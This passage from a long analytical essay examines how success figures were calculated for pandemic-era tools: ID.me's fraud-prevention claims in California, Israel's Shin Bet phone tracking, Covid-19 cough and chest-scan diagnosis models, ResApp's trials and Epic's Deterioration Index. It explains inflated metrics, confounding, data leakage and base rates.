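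The larger sum, $125 billion, is hard to reconcile with the roughly $181 billion that California paid in state and federal unemployment benefits over the pandemic. If the state really prevented $125 billion in losses, it would otherwise have paid $306 billion, 41% of it to the fraudsters who were stopped. ID.me began work seven months into the crisis, after EDD had paid out much of the $181 billion.

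### How a prevented-loss figure swells

EDD's data allow a rough test. According to the first assessment, 7.8 million people used ID.me for California unemployment claims between October 2020 and December 2022. Of these, 4.1 million proved their identity, 2,624,336 failed and 1.1 million abandoned the process. ID.me, which supplied the data, estimated that it had prevented fraud by 2,638,764 people, slightly more than the total number who failed.

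The estimate therefore assumes that no genuine person failed the check. Yet two-thirds of those who failed had not tried a video interview with an ID.me employee, the fallback for people the software could not verify. EDD noted that the interviews needed a broadband connection, which parts of California lack, and the average wait for an interview in early 2022 was 76 minutes.

A later edition of EDD's *Fraud Tools Assessment* shows how much the assumption matters. From January to November 2023, ID.me counted 78,247 of the 161,044 people who failed the check for unemployment benefits as fraudsters, or 49%. For disability benefits, the share was 8%. Fraud was more common during the pandemic, so the share then was probably higher than 49%, but almost certainly below 100%.

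The $125 billion figure also assumes that the 2.64 million blocked people would have taken an average of about $47,400 each. California's highest weekly benefit was $450. A thief who started claiming when ID.me arrived and drew that maximum until the emergency programs ended in September 2021 would have received about $32,000, including the $300 a week the federal government added in 2021.

| Number of fraudsters blocked | Loss per person | Total prevented |
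|---|---|---|
| 49% of those who failed, as in 2023 | $7,800, EDD's average in January 2021 | $10 billion |
| All 2.64 million | $7,800 | $20 billion |
| All 2.64 million | $32,000, the maximum | $85 billion |
| All 2.64 million | $47,400 | $125 billion |

Thieves might have drawn more than the average claimant, and some could have had payments backdated, although EDD had stopped doing this automatically. Still, multiplying ID.me's count of blocked people by one ordinary claim each does not give $125 billion. If the sum covers all the state's measures, as the letter to Congress implies, and EDD's other tools account for $43 billion, ID.me's share is $82 billion. That is about $31,000 a person, which assumes that nearly every blocked person would have received the maximum.

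Counting attempts instead of people would also raise the total. A thief may try the same stolen identity several times, or try hundreds of identities hoping a few get through. If an agency gives every attempt the value of a full claim, the total includes money that no one could have collected. A genuine applicant who fails twice and passes on the third try would add two prevented frauds. Counting people who abandoned the process would add as many as 1.1 million more.

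Finally, the calculation assumes that every blocked claim would otherwise have been paid in full. EDD had other checks, and its staff were already stopping huge numbers of claims before it began using ID.me. A fair estimate would count only the claims those checks would have missed, and only the payments that would have gone out before someone noticed the fraud.

EDD would struggle to produce that estimate because ID.me holds the identity data and EDD has no access to it. EDD's consultants reported that the information from ID.me was insufficient for a full assessment, so in September 2022 EDD began judging the tool by whether it met a federal technical standard for identity checks. An accredited outside assessor later confirmed that it did. Meeting the standard shows that ID.me follows an approved procedure, but not how many of the people it rejects are impostors. The State Auditor concluded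 in 2023 that EDD could not effectively measure the impact of its anti-fraud work because it did not know how many improper payments it had made.

### ID.me's national estimate

ID.me's chief executive, Blake Hall, also estimated losses for the whole country. NBC San Diego's *Unemployment Benefits Fraud Could Cost $300 Billion Nationwide* reported his initial warning that they might exceed $300 billion. In 2021 he raised the estimate to about $400 billion, roughly half of all the unemployment benefits paid in the pandemic.

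In November 2022 two House panels, the Oversight Committee and a subcommittee on the coronavirus crisis, reported that Hall's claim had no sound basis. They compared it with the $45.7 billion in potentially fraudulent payments that the Labor Department's inspector general had identified. They also described hours-long waits for ID.me's video interviews. According to the California Globe, a local news site, the panels called the claim "an apparent attempt to increase demand for ID.me's services". The company denied exaggerating the problem to win government business.

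The comparison was unfair to ID.me in one respect, because the inspector general had counted only payments with particular warning signs, such as Social Security numbers that belonged to dead people or appeared in claims in several states. The $45.7 billion figure was therefore closer to a minimum than an estimate of the total. Frank on Fraud's *ID.me Responds To Claims It Inflated COVID Fraud Losses*, a post on an industry blog, argued that both sides were probably wrong, since California and New York alone had lost about $31 billion.

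Later official estimates were higher. In September 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) put fraud in pandemic unemployment benefits at $100 billion to $135 billion. The Labor Department thought the GAO's method probably produced an overestimate, according to Biometric Update's *US pandemic fraud loss estimates keep rising*. The inspector general's March 2022 estimate of $163 billion covers all improper payments, including honest errors. Hall's $400 billion was about three times the top of the GAO's fraud range.

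ID.me saw applications rather than payments, which may help explain the gap. The company said that 35% of unemployment applications nationally were fraudulent. Even if that was right, the share of applications that are fraudulent can be far higher than the share of money lost, because thieves apply many times and states reject many of their claims. EDD repeated the 35% figure in a fact sheet in early 2021. The day after the Governor's Office announced the $125 billion, a press release from ID.me (2022) presented it as an accolade from the state. The company's data and the state's announcements now supported each other, with no outside check on either.

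### What the identity checks probably did achieve

The Legislative Analyst's Office criticized the freeze and recommended that lawmakers reject further Thomson Reuters contracts, but it viewed ID.me more favorably. It judged that ID.me's software had probably reduced fraud in the temporary federal programs and that hiring the company had been the right decision in 2020. Automatic identity checks also sent fewer claims to the slow manual process, so genuine claimants got their money sooner.

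The evidence for ID.me's effect on fraud is a graph of weekly applications. Applications to the federal program for the self-employed rose steeply in the summer of 2020, fell sharply after EDD stopped automatic backdating in September, and kept falling after ID.me arrived in October. The backdating change, which cost little, came first and probably caused much of the drop. ID.me may account for some of the later decline, but the graph does not show how much each change contributed.

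The office still advised lawmakers to pause before extending the contract. ID.me's chief executive had just admitted that the company compared applicants' faces with large databases as well as with their own documents, after telling clients otherwise. The office wanted the state to look at alternatives that relied less on facial recognition.

Since August 2025, EDD has used Socure as the first identity check for unemployment claimants and ID.me as the second. EDD's March 2026 announcement, *Strengthening Security and Access with Smarter Identity Verification*, reports that Socure verifies about 80% of customers within seconds. That figure measures speed, not how many impostors pass. The announcement also repeats that the state blocked $125 billion in identity fraud. The California State Auditor's *State High-Risk Audit Program* (2025) still lists the unemployment program as high-risk, partly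 because of improper payments. But EDD says that when neither tool can verify someone, its staff now review the claim by hand before making a decision.

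## Phone tracking of Covid-19 contacts in Israel

Israel's Health Ministry estimated how many more people would have died of Covid-19 if the security service had not tracked patients' phones. Officials also said the tracking had found nearly 30% of patients. By the same count, only 3.5% of the contacts located by the tracking tested positive.

### From a positive test to a quarantine order

In March 2020 the Israeli government authorized the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, to find people who had recently been near a Covid-19 patient. The service already had a database of phone records, nicknamed "the Tool", which the public first learned about that month. According to Brookings' *How Israel's COVID-19 mass surveillance operation works*, the Tool holds each phone's location, the antenna it connects to, its calls and texts and its browsing history, but not what people say or write.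 Cahane (2021), in *Israel's SIGINT Oversight Ecosystem*, traces its legal basis to a 2002 law that lets the prime minister set the rules for using the data and keeps those rules secret.

The Health Ministry sent the Shin Bet the names, identity numbers and phone numbers of new patients. In a mostly automated process, the service reconstructed where each patient's phone had been over the previous two weeks and looked for other phones nearby, to find anyone who had spent at least 15 minutes within two metres of the patient. The service sent back a spreadsheet, and the ministry texted the people on it. The text gave the date and hour when they had been "near" a patient and ordered them into quarantine at once. Quarantine lasted 14 days from the contact, and people who broke it risked heavy fines or jail.

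The tracking worked by matching locations, and officials have not described any use of machine learning. Most of the method is not public, including how the service estimated distances or handled doubtful matches.

The State Comptroller of Israel (2020), which audits the government, found that the service could not locate phones to within two metres. The ministry had warned before the program began that a list would not help it if the list included people who had not been close to a patient. Accuracy was worst indoors, where one patient might send a whole apartment building into quarantine, according to Israel Hayom's *Israel's virus surveillance tool tests its democratic norms*.

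### Two ratios from one count

Englman's auditors published the service's own counts for two periods. Tracking stopped in June 2020, when infections were low, and resumed on 1 July.

| | 17 March to 8 June | 1 July to 3 August | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the ministry referred | 16,869 | 45,350 | 62,219 |
| Patients whose contacts the service traced | 12,063 | 31,187 | 43,250 |
| Contacts located | 149,592 | 349,985 | 499,577 |
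| Contacts who tested positive | 4,444 | 13,275 | 17,719 |
| Positive contacts as a share of patients referred | 26.3% | 29.3% | 28.5% |
| Positive contacts as a share of contacts located | 3.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |

The 28.5% is close to recall, and the 3.5% is close to precision. The Shin Bet tracked both and called the share of patients "BDA", short for battle damage assessment, the military term for estimating what a strike destroyed.

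Locating more people can raise the share of patients found but never lower it, so quarantining the whole country would have produced a share of 100%. The service did not trace contacts of children under 14 or of the many adults for whom it had no working number. The audit's English summary, the State Comptroller of Israel's *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*, labels the 28.5% as a share of the patients "examined" by the service. It is a share of all 62,219 patients referred, and the service traced contacts for only 43,250 of them.

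From the start, officials preferred to cite the share of patients that the tracking found. In the spring of 2020 the ministry's head of public health told lawmakers that without the Shin Bet, more than 60% of the people who needed to quarantine would not have been found, the news site Ynet reported. On 29 April the ministry told a parliamentary committee that if the tracking stopped, it would fail to reach at least a third of the people who would become ill and infectious, according to Englman's audit. The tool had helped identify 4,089 cases by 10 May, the business newspaper Calcalist reported, which was about a quarter of Israel's confirmed cases.

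The service once published a figure for the people it had flagged. Ynet's *Shin Bet coronavirus tracking* reported that 5,516 people, about 7% of those who received a message, had tested positive by 29 April. The audit's count for the whole period to 8 June is lower, at 4,444, so either the two counts measure different things or at least one is wrong.

The Shin Bet replied to the audit that the share of contacts testing positive had since risen to 4.6%, and that it was 7.3% for the second period after removing relatives and contacts counted twice. The State Comptroller of Israel (2020) published a second audit alongside the first, covering the ministry's interviewers, and its data support the reply. Between 1 July and 26 August the Shin Bet reported 726,510 contacts, but the ministry's breakdown lists only 434,200 people found by phone tracking. About 34,000 of them tested positive, which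 is 4.7% of the contacts and 7.8% of the people. So the 3.5% probably understates the share of people sent home who had the virus.

### Interviews, and the people nobody flagged

The ministry also traced contacts by asking patients whom they had met. Of the 172,261 people its interviewers identified between 1 July and 26 August, 41,220 tested positive, or 23.9%. The Shin Bet had also flagged some of them.

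Neither audit compares these rates with the infection rate among people nobody had flagged. Readers can calculate that rate from the two audits together, using Israel's population of about 9.2 million.

| Who flagged the person, 1 July to 26 August 2020 | People | Tested positive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewers and the Shin Bet | 39,499 | 13,177 | 33% |
| Interviewers only | 132,762 | 28,043 | 21% |
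| The Shin Bet only | 394,701 | 20,792 | 5.3% |
| Nobody | about 8.6 million | 21,334 | 0.25% |

People flagged only by the Shin Bet were about 21 times as likely to test positive as people nobody had flagged. The tracking was therefore much better than picking people at random, but it sent home 19 people for each infection that it alone found, compared with fewer than five for the interviewers.

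All these rates are uncertain because few people were tested. *Evaluating the Efficiency of Contact Tracing Technologies* (Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz, 2020) reports that only 20.7% of those who received a quarantine text had been tested. If the untested had been infected as often as the tested, the true infection rate among people texted would be nearly five times the recorded one. The true rate was probably well below that, because people with symptoms are more likely to seek a test. Many infections among people who were not flagged also went unrecorded.

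Comparing with the whole country also makes the tracking look better than it was, because phones near a patient's phone tend to belong to people from the same neighbourhoods, where infections were already more common. A stricter baseline would be people who were in the same area but not close to a patient. During the first period, Shin Bet researchers used anonymous data to study people who had not met a patient but were in an area with many patients. The service's lawyers stopped the work because the government had not authorized it, so this test would need new legal powers.

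A low rate does not prove that the locations were wrong, either. Most people who spend 15 minutes near a patient do not catch the virus, so even perfect location matching would have sent home many healthy people.

The Shin Bet and the ministry objected that the comparison with interviews was unfair, because the service filters out a patient's immediate family, who are the most likely to be infected. Englman replied that this explained only part of the gap, but he gave no calculation. The filter could explain the whole gap. If relatives made up two-thirds of the people found only by interviewers, and 30% of them tested positive, the other third would need a rate of only about 3% to produce the group's overall rate. That is lower than the 5.3% for people found only by phone. The ministry could have resolved this by publishing the interview rate without relatives.

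### What the appeals measured

According to The Jerusalem Post, the ministry sent 70,949 texts in the first week of July 2020, and about a third of the recipients appealed, insisting that the text was a mistake. The newspaper also reported that a ministry official said more than 12,000 people had gone into quarantine by mistake. By 26 August the ministry had received 173,927 appeals and released 108,262 people, equal to 62% of the appeals.

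These releases are poor evidence of location errors. The ministry would release people who declared that they had kept two metres from the patient and that both had worn masks. Such a person may have been where the phone data put them. Others may have said whatever would get them released. By 19 August the ministry had sent the Shin Bet only 528 appeals to check, mostly from people who denied having been near the patient. The results of those checks could have shown how often the matching failed, at least among people who appealed, but the audit does not give them.

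### One report, opposite headlines

Englman published both audits in the same special report in October 2020. The Jerusalem Post's *End Shin Bet surveillance of corona-infected citizens* presented the report as a call to stop the program, though Englman's wording was more cautious. Druckman wrote in *State comptroller highlights shortfalls of Israel's coronavirus response* that the report had found the tracking inefficient.

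A day later, *Phone tracing of corona patients more effective that traditional contact tracing* (Shoval and Yasur Beit-Or, 2020) drew the opposite conclusion from the audit of the interviewers, which showed that the Shin Bet had located three times as many people as the interviewers had. The article called these 394,701 people "corona patients", although the whole country had only 83,346 new cases in the period. The Shin Bet had flagged these people, but about 374,000 of them did not test positive.

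The Jerusalem Post also overstated the Shin Bet's results, writing that the service had located 30% of infected people "beyond" those whom interviewers could find. The 28.5% includes people whom interviewers also found. In July and August, the service alone had flagged about a quarter of new patients.

### The ministry's later totals

In January 2021 Israel Hayom published the ministry's totals since July, which made the two methods look much more alike.

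| | Sent into quarantine | Found infected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone tracking | 950,000 | 46,000 | 4.8% |
| Ordinary contact tracing | 900,000 | 63,000 | 7.0% |

In the audit, 23.9% of the contacts found by ordinary tracing had tested positive. If both sources counted the same way, interviewers must have found about 728,000 contacts after 26 August, of whom only 3% tested positive. There is no full explanation for what would be such a large drop.

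Part of the answer is that interviewers began to quarantine many more people. Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz cite the ministry's report from early September, a week after the one the auditors used. In that week the number of people quarantined through interviews rose by 72%, to 295,647, while confirmed cases rose by 16%. If interviewers were still finding about half of new patients, their rate had dropped to around 16%. The army had begun to take over the interviews and wanted ten contacts from each patient. Schools reopened on 1 September, which may have put whole classes into quarantine. The ministry may also have changed what it counted.

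The number of infected contacts also looks too low. The State Comptroller of Israel's follow-up audit, *Epidemiological Investigations to Break the Covid-19 Infection Chains* (2021), found that by 27 January 2021 one method or the other had flagged 287,566 of the country's 598,207 confirmed patients before their diagnosis. The ministry's totals add up to only 109,000. The first wave was small, so nearly all the other 178,000 would have to come from about three weeks in January. That is possible only if tracers flagged almost every new patient in those weeks, compared with 48% over the whole period. The ministry's totals probably leave out many infected contacts, so neither the 4.8% nor the 7.0% is reliable.

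Shwartz Altshuler disputed the totals at the time. She estimated that the program had wrongly quarantined at least 100,000 people.

### Three hundred lives

In response to the October 2020 audit, the Shin Bet cited a ministry report published the day before. According to the report, the surveillance located 59,326 infected people whom nobody else had found and prevented a further 40,546 infections, 860 serious illnesses and 304 deaths. The intelligence minister, Eli Cohen, repeated the figures of some 300 lives saved and the 30% of patients. The Jerusalem Post's account doesn't include a method for the estimate.

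The numbers appear to come from a simple calculation, in which each infected person the tool found would otherwise have infected 0.68 others, and one in 133 of those would have died. The result then depends on the 59,326 and the 0.68.

The October figure of 59,326 conflicts with the ministry's own later total. In January 2021 the ministry counted 46,000 infected people found by the tool since July, including any whom interviewers also found. Adding the 4,444 from the spring brings the total to only 50,444. Using 46,000 in the same calculation gives about 236 deaths prevented.

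The 0.68 depends on how quickly people went into quarantine. Shin Bet staff told the auditors that patients waited an average of three and a half days for a test result, and the service could start tracing only after that. The ministry then took a median of five hours to send the texts. By then some contacts had passed the virus on, and others had developed symptoms and stayed at home anyway.

The ministry had the data for a better estimate. In July and August, about 20,800 infected people had been flagged only by the Shin Bet, and about 21,300 had not been flagged at all. Interviewers asked patients in both groups about their contacts, so the ministry could have counted how many people each group infected. If the flagged patients infected fewer people than unflagged patients of the same age, from the same towns and in the same weeks, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of infections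 directly prevented. To estimate deaths prevented, the ministry would also need the ages of the people spared infection, because the risk of dying rises steeply with age.

That estimate could be too low, because each prevented infection may prevent others. It could also be too high, because a larger team of interviewers might have found some of the same people. In September 2020 Israel had one interviewer for every 9,000 residents, while Germany had one for every 4,000. Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz argue that the government relied on the tool instead of investing in interviewers. They also point out that Israel needed a second lockdown that month despite the tracking. But the country had reopened before then, and nobody knows how bad the second wave would have been without the tool.

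### The tracking returns

In December 2020 the Shin Bet said it would begin to phase out the tracking because the ministry's own tracing had greatly improved (Yasur Beit-Or and Kahana, 2020, *Shin Bet to phase out corona patients' phone tracing*). The follow-up audit in 2021 recommended that the ministry and the Shin Bet analyse how many contacts and confirmed cases each method had found, to establish what each could contribute.

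In late 2021 the government moved to resume the tracking. Englman objected that it "was not found to be efficient enough" and that many people had isolated unnecessarily (Ynet, *Comptroller says Shin Bet phone tracking 'not efficient'*). He again cited the 3.5% figure, which covered the period up to 3 August 2020, and did not mention the service's correction to 7.3%.

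## Covid-19 diagnosis from coughs and chest scans

Israel's Health Ministry took its tracking figures from the people it had sent into quarantine, whereas developers of diagnostic software usually publish a success figure before anyone uses the product. They calculate it on a test set, a collection of cases with known answers that they keep out of the training data. Even a correctly calculated figure can mislead if the infected and uninfected people in the test set differ in ways that they do not among the people the software is meant for.

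### Coughs collected through a website

In September 2020, Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings*, which described a machine learning model that diagnosed Covid-19 from the sound of a forced cough. They reported a sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 98.5% and a false positive rate of 5.8%.

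In April and May 2020, volunteers visited the project's website, coughed into a phone or computer, and answered ten multiple-choice questions, including whether they had Covid-19 and how they knew. Some reported an official test, some a doctor's opinion, and some only their own judgement. The researchers took all 2,660 people who reported having the disease and added the same number, chosen at random, who reported not having it. They trained the model on four-fifths of these people and tested it on the other 1,064.

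The 98.5% recall applies only to people in the test set who reported an official test. Recall for the whole test set was 94%, at a threshold the researchers chose to keep recall high. They later call the 98.5% an "accuracy", although the accuracy in their results is 97.1%.

The larger problem is that the researchers did not balance the two groups by age, country or any other trait, because they wanted a sample that resembled people who would volunteer for screening. The model could therefore use any difference between the groups that a microphone picks up, and the same laboratory had already predicted people's sex and mother tongue from a single cough. One component of the Covid-19 model was first trained to tell English speakers from Spanish speakers, and the researchers found it the most useful part. They intended it to learn about lungs and airways, and perhaps it did. But if infected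 volunteers that spring were more likely to speak one of the two languages, the component would also have helped by recognizing the language.

Laguarta and colleagues proposed using their model to screen students, workers and commuters daily. Half of the people in their test set were infected, a far higher share than any workplace would have. If 1% of the people screened were infected, the published rates imply that about 15% of those flagged would be infected. The false positive rate was 16.8% among people without symptoms, so at the same 1% infection rate the model would flag about 17 uninfected people for each infected one.

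The researchers foresaw this and suggested testing people in groups of 25, with follow-up only if the model flagged at least three. They wrote that only 1% of uninfected groups would reach that threshold. At a false positive rate of 5.8%, about 17% would. The 1% figure is correct only if the rate is near 1.8%, so they may have assumed a stricter setting than the one used for the headline result.

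### One question about symptoms

The UK Health Security Agency, the Alan Turing Institute and several universities ran a much larger study as part of the British government's pandemic response. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analysed recordings from 67,842 volunteers of coughs, sharp breaths out and a spoken sentence, made between March 2021 and March 2022. The researchers took every diagnosis from official records of laboratory tests, which showed that 23,514 of the volunteers were infected. They fixed their analysis plan in advance.

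Their best model, which used the sentence, had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.85. Lowering a model's threshold raises both its recall and its false positive rate, and the curve plots one against the other at every possible threshold. The area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen infected person scores higher than a randomly chosen uninfected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Because the AUC does not depend on the base rate, it is useful for comparing models, but a deployer can't tell from it how many flags will be right.

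A single question, whether the person has any symptoms, provides a baseline for the 0.85. In the British sample, 96% of infected people had symptoms and 27% of uninfected people did. Suppose we pick one person from each group. The question ranks them correctly if only the infected one says yes, and a tie counts as half. With recall r and false positive rate f,

AUC = r(1 − f) + ½[r·f + (1 − r)(1 − f)] = (1 + r − f) / 2

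which comes to about 0.85. The question does as well as the model.

The model does so well because of how people entered the study. Many volunteers came from the national testing service, which mostly tested people because they had reported symptoms. Others came from a survey that tested a random sample of the population, most of them healthy. Infection and symptoms were therefore much more closely linked among the volunteers than in the general population, where the researchers assume that 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people have symptoms. Symptoms were a confounder, a third factor tied to both the diagnosis and the sound of the voice, so a model that had learned only to recognize people who sound ill would have scored well.

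To remove this advantage, Coppock and colleagues built a matched test set. They paired each infected person with an uninfected one of the same sex and ten-year age band who had given the same answers about symptoms and joined the study by the same route. This left 907 people in each group. On this set, the model's score fell to 0.62.

| Test group | Model using sound | One question about symptoms |
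|---|---|---|
| Volunteers as recruited | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Infected and uninfected people matched | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Simulated general population | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The matched score measures whether sound adds anything to what people can report about themselves. Covid-19 does cause coughs, so a model that detects a cough is picking up a real effect of the disease. Matching removes that effect along with the differences caused by how participants were recruited. The last row of the table is the fairer test of practical use. A fuller questionnaire with age and sex scored 0.76, and adding the sound model raised the score to 0.79.

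That gain is too large to be due to chance, so the paper's title slightly overstates its results. The gain's practical value is less clear. When Coppock and colleagues weighed preventing infections against isolating healthy people, neither the questionnaire alone nor the combination was better in every setting. Some of the remaining signal may also come from differences the researchers didn't record, such as background noise, but their tests for this were inconclusive.

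The study shows that a high score on unmatched volunteers is weak evidence that a model can detect Covid-19. It did not test MIT's model, so it does not prove that the 98.5% came from symptoms or language. The researchers found 93 earlier papers on diagnosing Covid-19 from sound, 44 of which reported scores above 0.90.

### ResApp's two trials

The Brisbane firm ResApp tested its cough software in two trials, and money depended on the result of the second. On 21 March 2022 it announced that the machine learning software had detected 92% of infections in a trial of 741 patients in the United States and India, 446 of them infected. The announcement, ResApp Health's *Detecting COVID-19 using only a smartphone* (2022), calls the trial exploratory. The technology site New Atlas reported a false positive rate of 20%.

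Pfizer soon offered to buy ResApp at a price that depended on the results of an independent study. Stockhead's *ResApp’s independent study of cough app falls short* gives the terms and the results.

| | Recall | False positive rate | Precision if 2% are infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot trial | 92% | 20% | 9% |
| Pfizer's requirement | at least 86% | at most 29% | 6% |
| Independent study | 84% | 42% | 4% |

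Recall missed the requirement by two points, which might be bad luck, but the false positive rate missed by 13. By 23 June, when BioWorld reported the failure, Pfizer had cut its offer from 20.7 to 14.6 Australian cents a share. According to the Albany Advertiser's *ResApp Health says more work needed on COVID-19 cough test algorithm*, ResApp conceded that the result was "significantly lower" than the pilot's and that the algorithm needed more research to become commercially viable.

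The cause of the drop is uncertain. Developers who adjust a threshold on the same patients they report on tend to get results they cannot repeat, and such adjustments are easy to make in an exploratory trial. The uninfected people in the second study may also have had more coughs and colds, which would explain why false positives rose far more than recall fell.

The last column of the table matters most for the places where ResApp hoped to sell the test, which MobiHealthNews' *Smartphone-based COVID-19 detection test from Australia shows high accuracy* lists as workplaces, schools, sports venues and care homes for the elderly. If 2% of the people tested there were infected, about 11 of every 12 people flagged would have been healthy, even on the pilot's figures.

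Pfizer's terms set a standard for both missed cases and false alarms before the study began, whereas New York's gunshot contract penalized only missed or misplaced shots. Pfizer still bought the company later in 2022, for nearly A$180 million. Courty's *Pfizer pays $179m for Brisbane company behind smartphone app*, a news story about the completed sale, again cited the 92%.

### Scans that give away the answer

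Researchers trying to diagnose Covid-19 from chest X-rays and CT scans mostly had no patients of their own, so many used public collections of images. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) screened 2,212 papers from the first nine months of 2020 and examined 61 in detail. They judged none of the models fit for clinical use. In the 2021 journal version, they included 62 papers and reached the same conclusion, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Machine learning for Covid-19 diagnosis promising but still too flawed*.

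The University of Cambridge's summary, *Novel Coronavirus SARS-CoV-2*, made the finding sound broader by saying that none of more than 300 models was suitable for detecting the disease. The reviewers had set aside about 250 of the papers because their methods were too poorly documented to reproduce. They wrote that this was not a judgement on a model's quality, though a hospital could hardly rely on a model that nobody can reproduce.

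In 16 of the 61 papers, the comparison group came from a collection of pneumonia X-rays of children aged one to five, while the Covid-19 patients were adults. A model that had learned only to tell adults from young children would score almost perfectly on such a test set, but on an adult ward it would flag every patient as having Covid-19.

Hospitals differ in their scanners, image processing and labels, so if the infected and uninfected images come from different places, a model can tell them apart by their source instead of by signs of disease. Roberts and colleagues cite an experiment that removed the lungs from the X-rays. The model could still identify which collection an image came from, with an AUC of at least 0.92, and could "diagnose" Covid-19 with an AUC of 0.68. Very sick patients also tend to have their X-rays taken from the front because they cannot stand, so a model may learn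 to recognize the camera's position instead of the disease.

Duplicated images cause a different error, data leakage, in which information about the test answers gets into the training data, so the model scores better on the test than it would on new cases. Suppose a model diagnoses 70% of new scans correctly, and its developers test it on 1,000 scans, 400 of which were also in the training data. If it has memorized those 400, it gets them all right, along with 420 of the other 600, and the developers report an accuracy of 82%. If the overlap were 800 scans, they would report 94% for the same model. Removing the duplicates from the test and recalculating accuracy would bring the figure back to about 70%.

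Researchers can let training data leak into the test set without noticing. Some public collections consist of other collections under a new name, which Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein datasets". One team tested its model on what it believed was outside data, but that collection already contained the images used for training. Many developers also cut each CT scan into flat slices and treat every slice as a separate case. With ten slices per patient and a random four-fifths of all slices used for training, nearly every slice in the test set comes from a patient the model has already seen. The British violence model's coding flaw may have been leakage too, if it let in records from after an offence.

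Removing duplicates does not fix confounding, and testing on outside data may not reveal it either. The study *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that X-ray models owed most of their performance to confounders. According to the study, the same confounders can appear in outside data, where a model that relies on them will still score well.

### A hospital score used before anyone had checked it

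Hospitals used the Deterioration Index, a machine learning model sold by Epic, on thousands of Covid-19 patients before there was published evidence that it worked for these patients. Epic is a large American supplier of electronic health records. Its model turns a patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into a score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 minutes, to warn staff that the patient may need intensive care.

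On 22 April 2020, Epic published *Artificial Intelligence Triggers Fast, Lifesaving Care for COVID-19 Patients* (2020), in which a doctor says the model is "helping save lives". The announcement also says that Epic had enlisted research organizations to validate the model for Covid-19. Two days later, KFF Health News' *'Err On The Side Of Patient Care'* (2020) summarized a report that doctors felt they could not wait for validation, which can take months or years.

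In May Epic (2020) announced that 21 organizations were using the score for more than 16,000 Covid-19 patients, and gave results from one of them, Parkview Health. Of patients with a score in the middle zone, 75% eventually went to intensive care. This is a precision, and readers cannot tell how much the score added without knowing what share of all Covid-19 patients went to intensive care. Staff could see the score, so high scores may have prompted some transfers. Epic also reported that the model had shown a high risk more than three hours ahead in over 40% of cases where a patient needed a ventilator. In the other cases, up to 60%, it gave a shorter warning or none.

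The University of Michigan's hospital expected to run out of beds and needed to know which patients it could safely send to a field hospital. Singh (2020), in *Validating a widely implemented deterioration index model among hospitalized COVID-19 patients*, tested the score on 174 patients, 61 of whom deteriorated, meaning they died or needed intensive care or a ventilator. The AUC was 0.76. Of the 17% of patients with the highest scores, 80% deteriorated, which is about 24 of the 61. Among the 109 patients who had been stable for two days, the score classed 14 as low-risk, and one of the 14 deteriorated.

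After testing more patients, Singh's team found a threshold below which 90% of patients did not need intensive care. "Is that enough to make a decision on? We didn't think so," Singh told Reuter (2021, *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models*). The hospital never needed the field hospital plan, and its rapid response teams used the score only as a prompt to check on patients.

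Later studies were more favorable to Epic's figure than this early result might suggest. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled independent tests of the company's models and compared the AUCs with Epic's own.

| Epic model | Epic's AUC | Independent studies, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | 0.80 | 0.79 |
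| Sepsis | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Hospital readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death within a year or less | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The Deterioration Index held up best, though its AUC in Covid-19 patients alone ranged from 0.63 to 0.80. Precision can also vary widely at an AUC near 0.80. At the threshold used for Michigan's Covid-19 patients, about a quarter of whom deteriorated, 74% of flags were correct. In a study of seven Yale hospitals, where deterioration was much rarer, 14% were correct at one threshold and 6% at a lower one.

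Measured performance also depends on whether evaluators count individual scores or hospital stays. In *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023) examined more than five million scores from 13,737 patients. The index performed acceptably when they counted each score separately and poorly when they counted each hospital stay once. Patients averaged over 360 scores each, so a long, uneventful stay can supply hundreds of correct predictions.

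### What hospitals used, and what has changed

Of the systems in this section, only Epic's score was widely used on patients. MIT's researchers had begun hospital trials of their tool and agreed to demonstrate it at a large company. ResApp had only started approaching regulators when it announced its pilot. The review of scan models covered research papers, so it does not show which commercial scan software hospitals bought.

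Reuter contacted 80 American hospitals in early 2021. Of the 26 that replied, 12 had used machine learning or automated decision tools in their pandemic response, mostly to predict who would test positive or deteriorate, or to identify who should get scarce treatment. Regulators had not cleared any of the models the hospitals built themselves. Duke Health and the University of California, San Francisco, chose not to use any.

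Independent checking has since become more common. In early 2021 Michigan's was the only published study of the Deterioration Index. By August 2025 Patel and colleagues could draw on seven, and on 22 studies of Epic's models overall. Epic now advises hospitals to adapt the second version of its sepsis model to their own patients, using at least 35,000 visits. However, most of the 22 studies came after hospitals had started using the models, and few tested whether, for example, 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% deteriorated. Patel and colleagues still urged hospitals to run a model silently on their own patients before staff act on it. They found only one published outside test of any second-version model, and Epic's own performance figures are in documents that require institutional access.

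## A welfare model that Amsterdam tested and dropped

Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a machine learning model for welfare applications, in much the same way that Patel and colleagues recommend to hospitals. The city first ran the model on old applications, where its output could not affect anyone, and then on new ones for about three months in 2023. The model performed poorly on the new applications, and the city ended the project.

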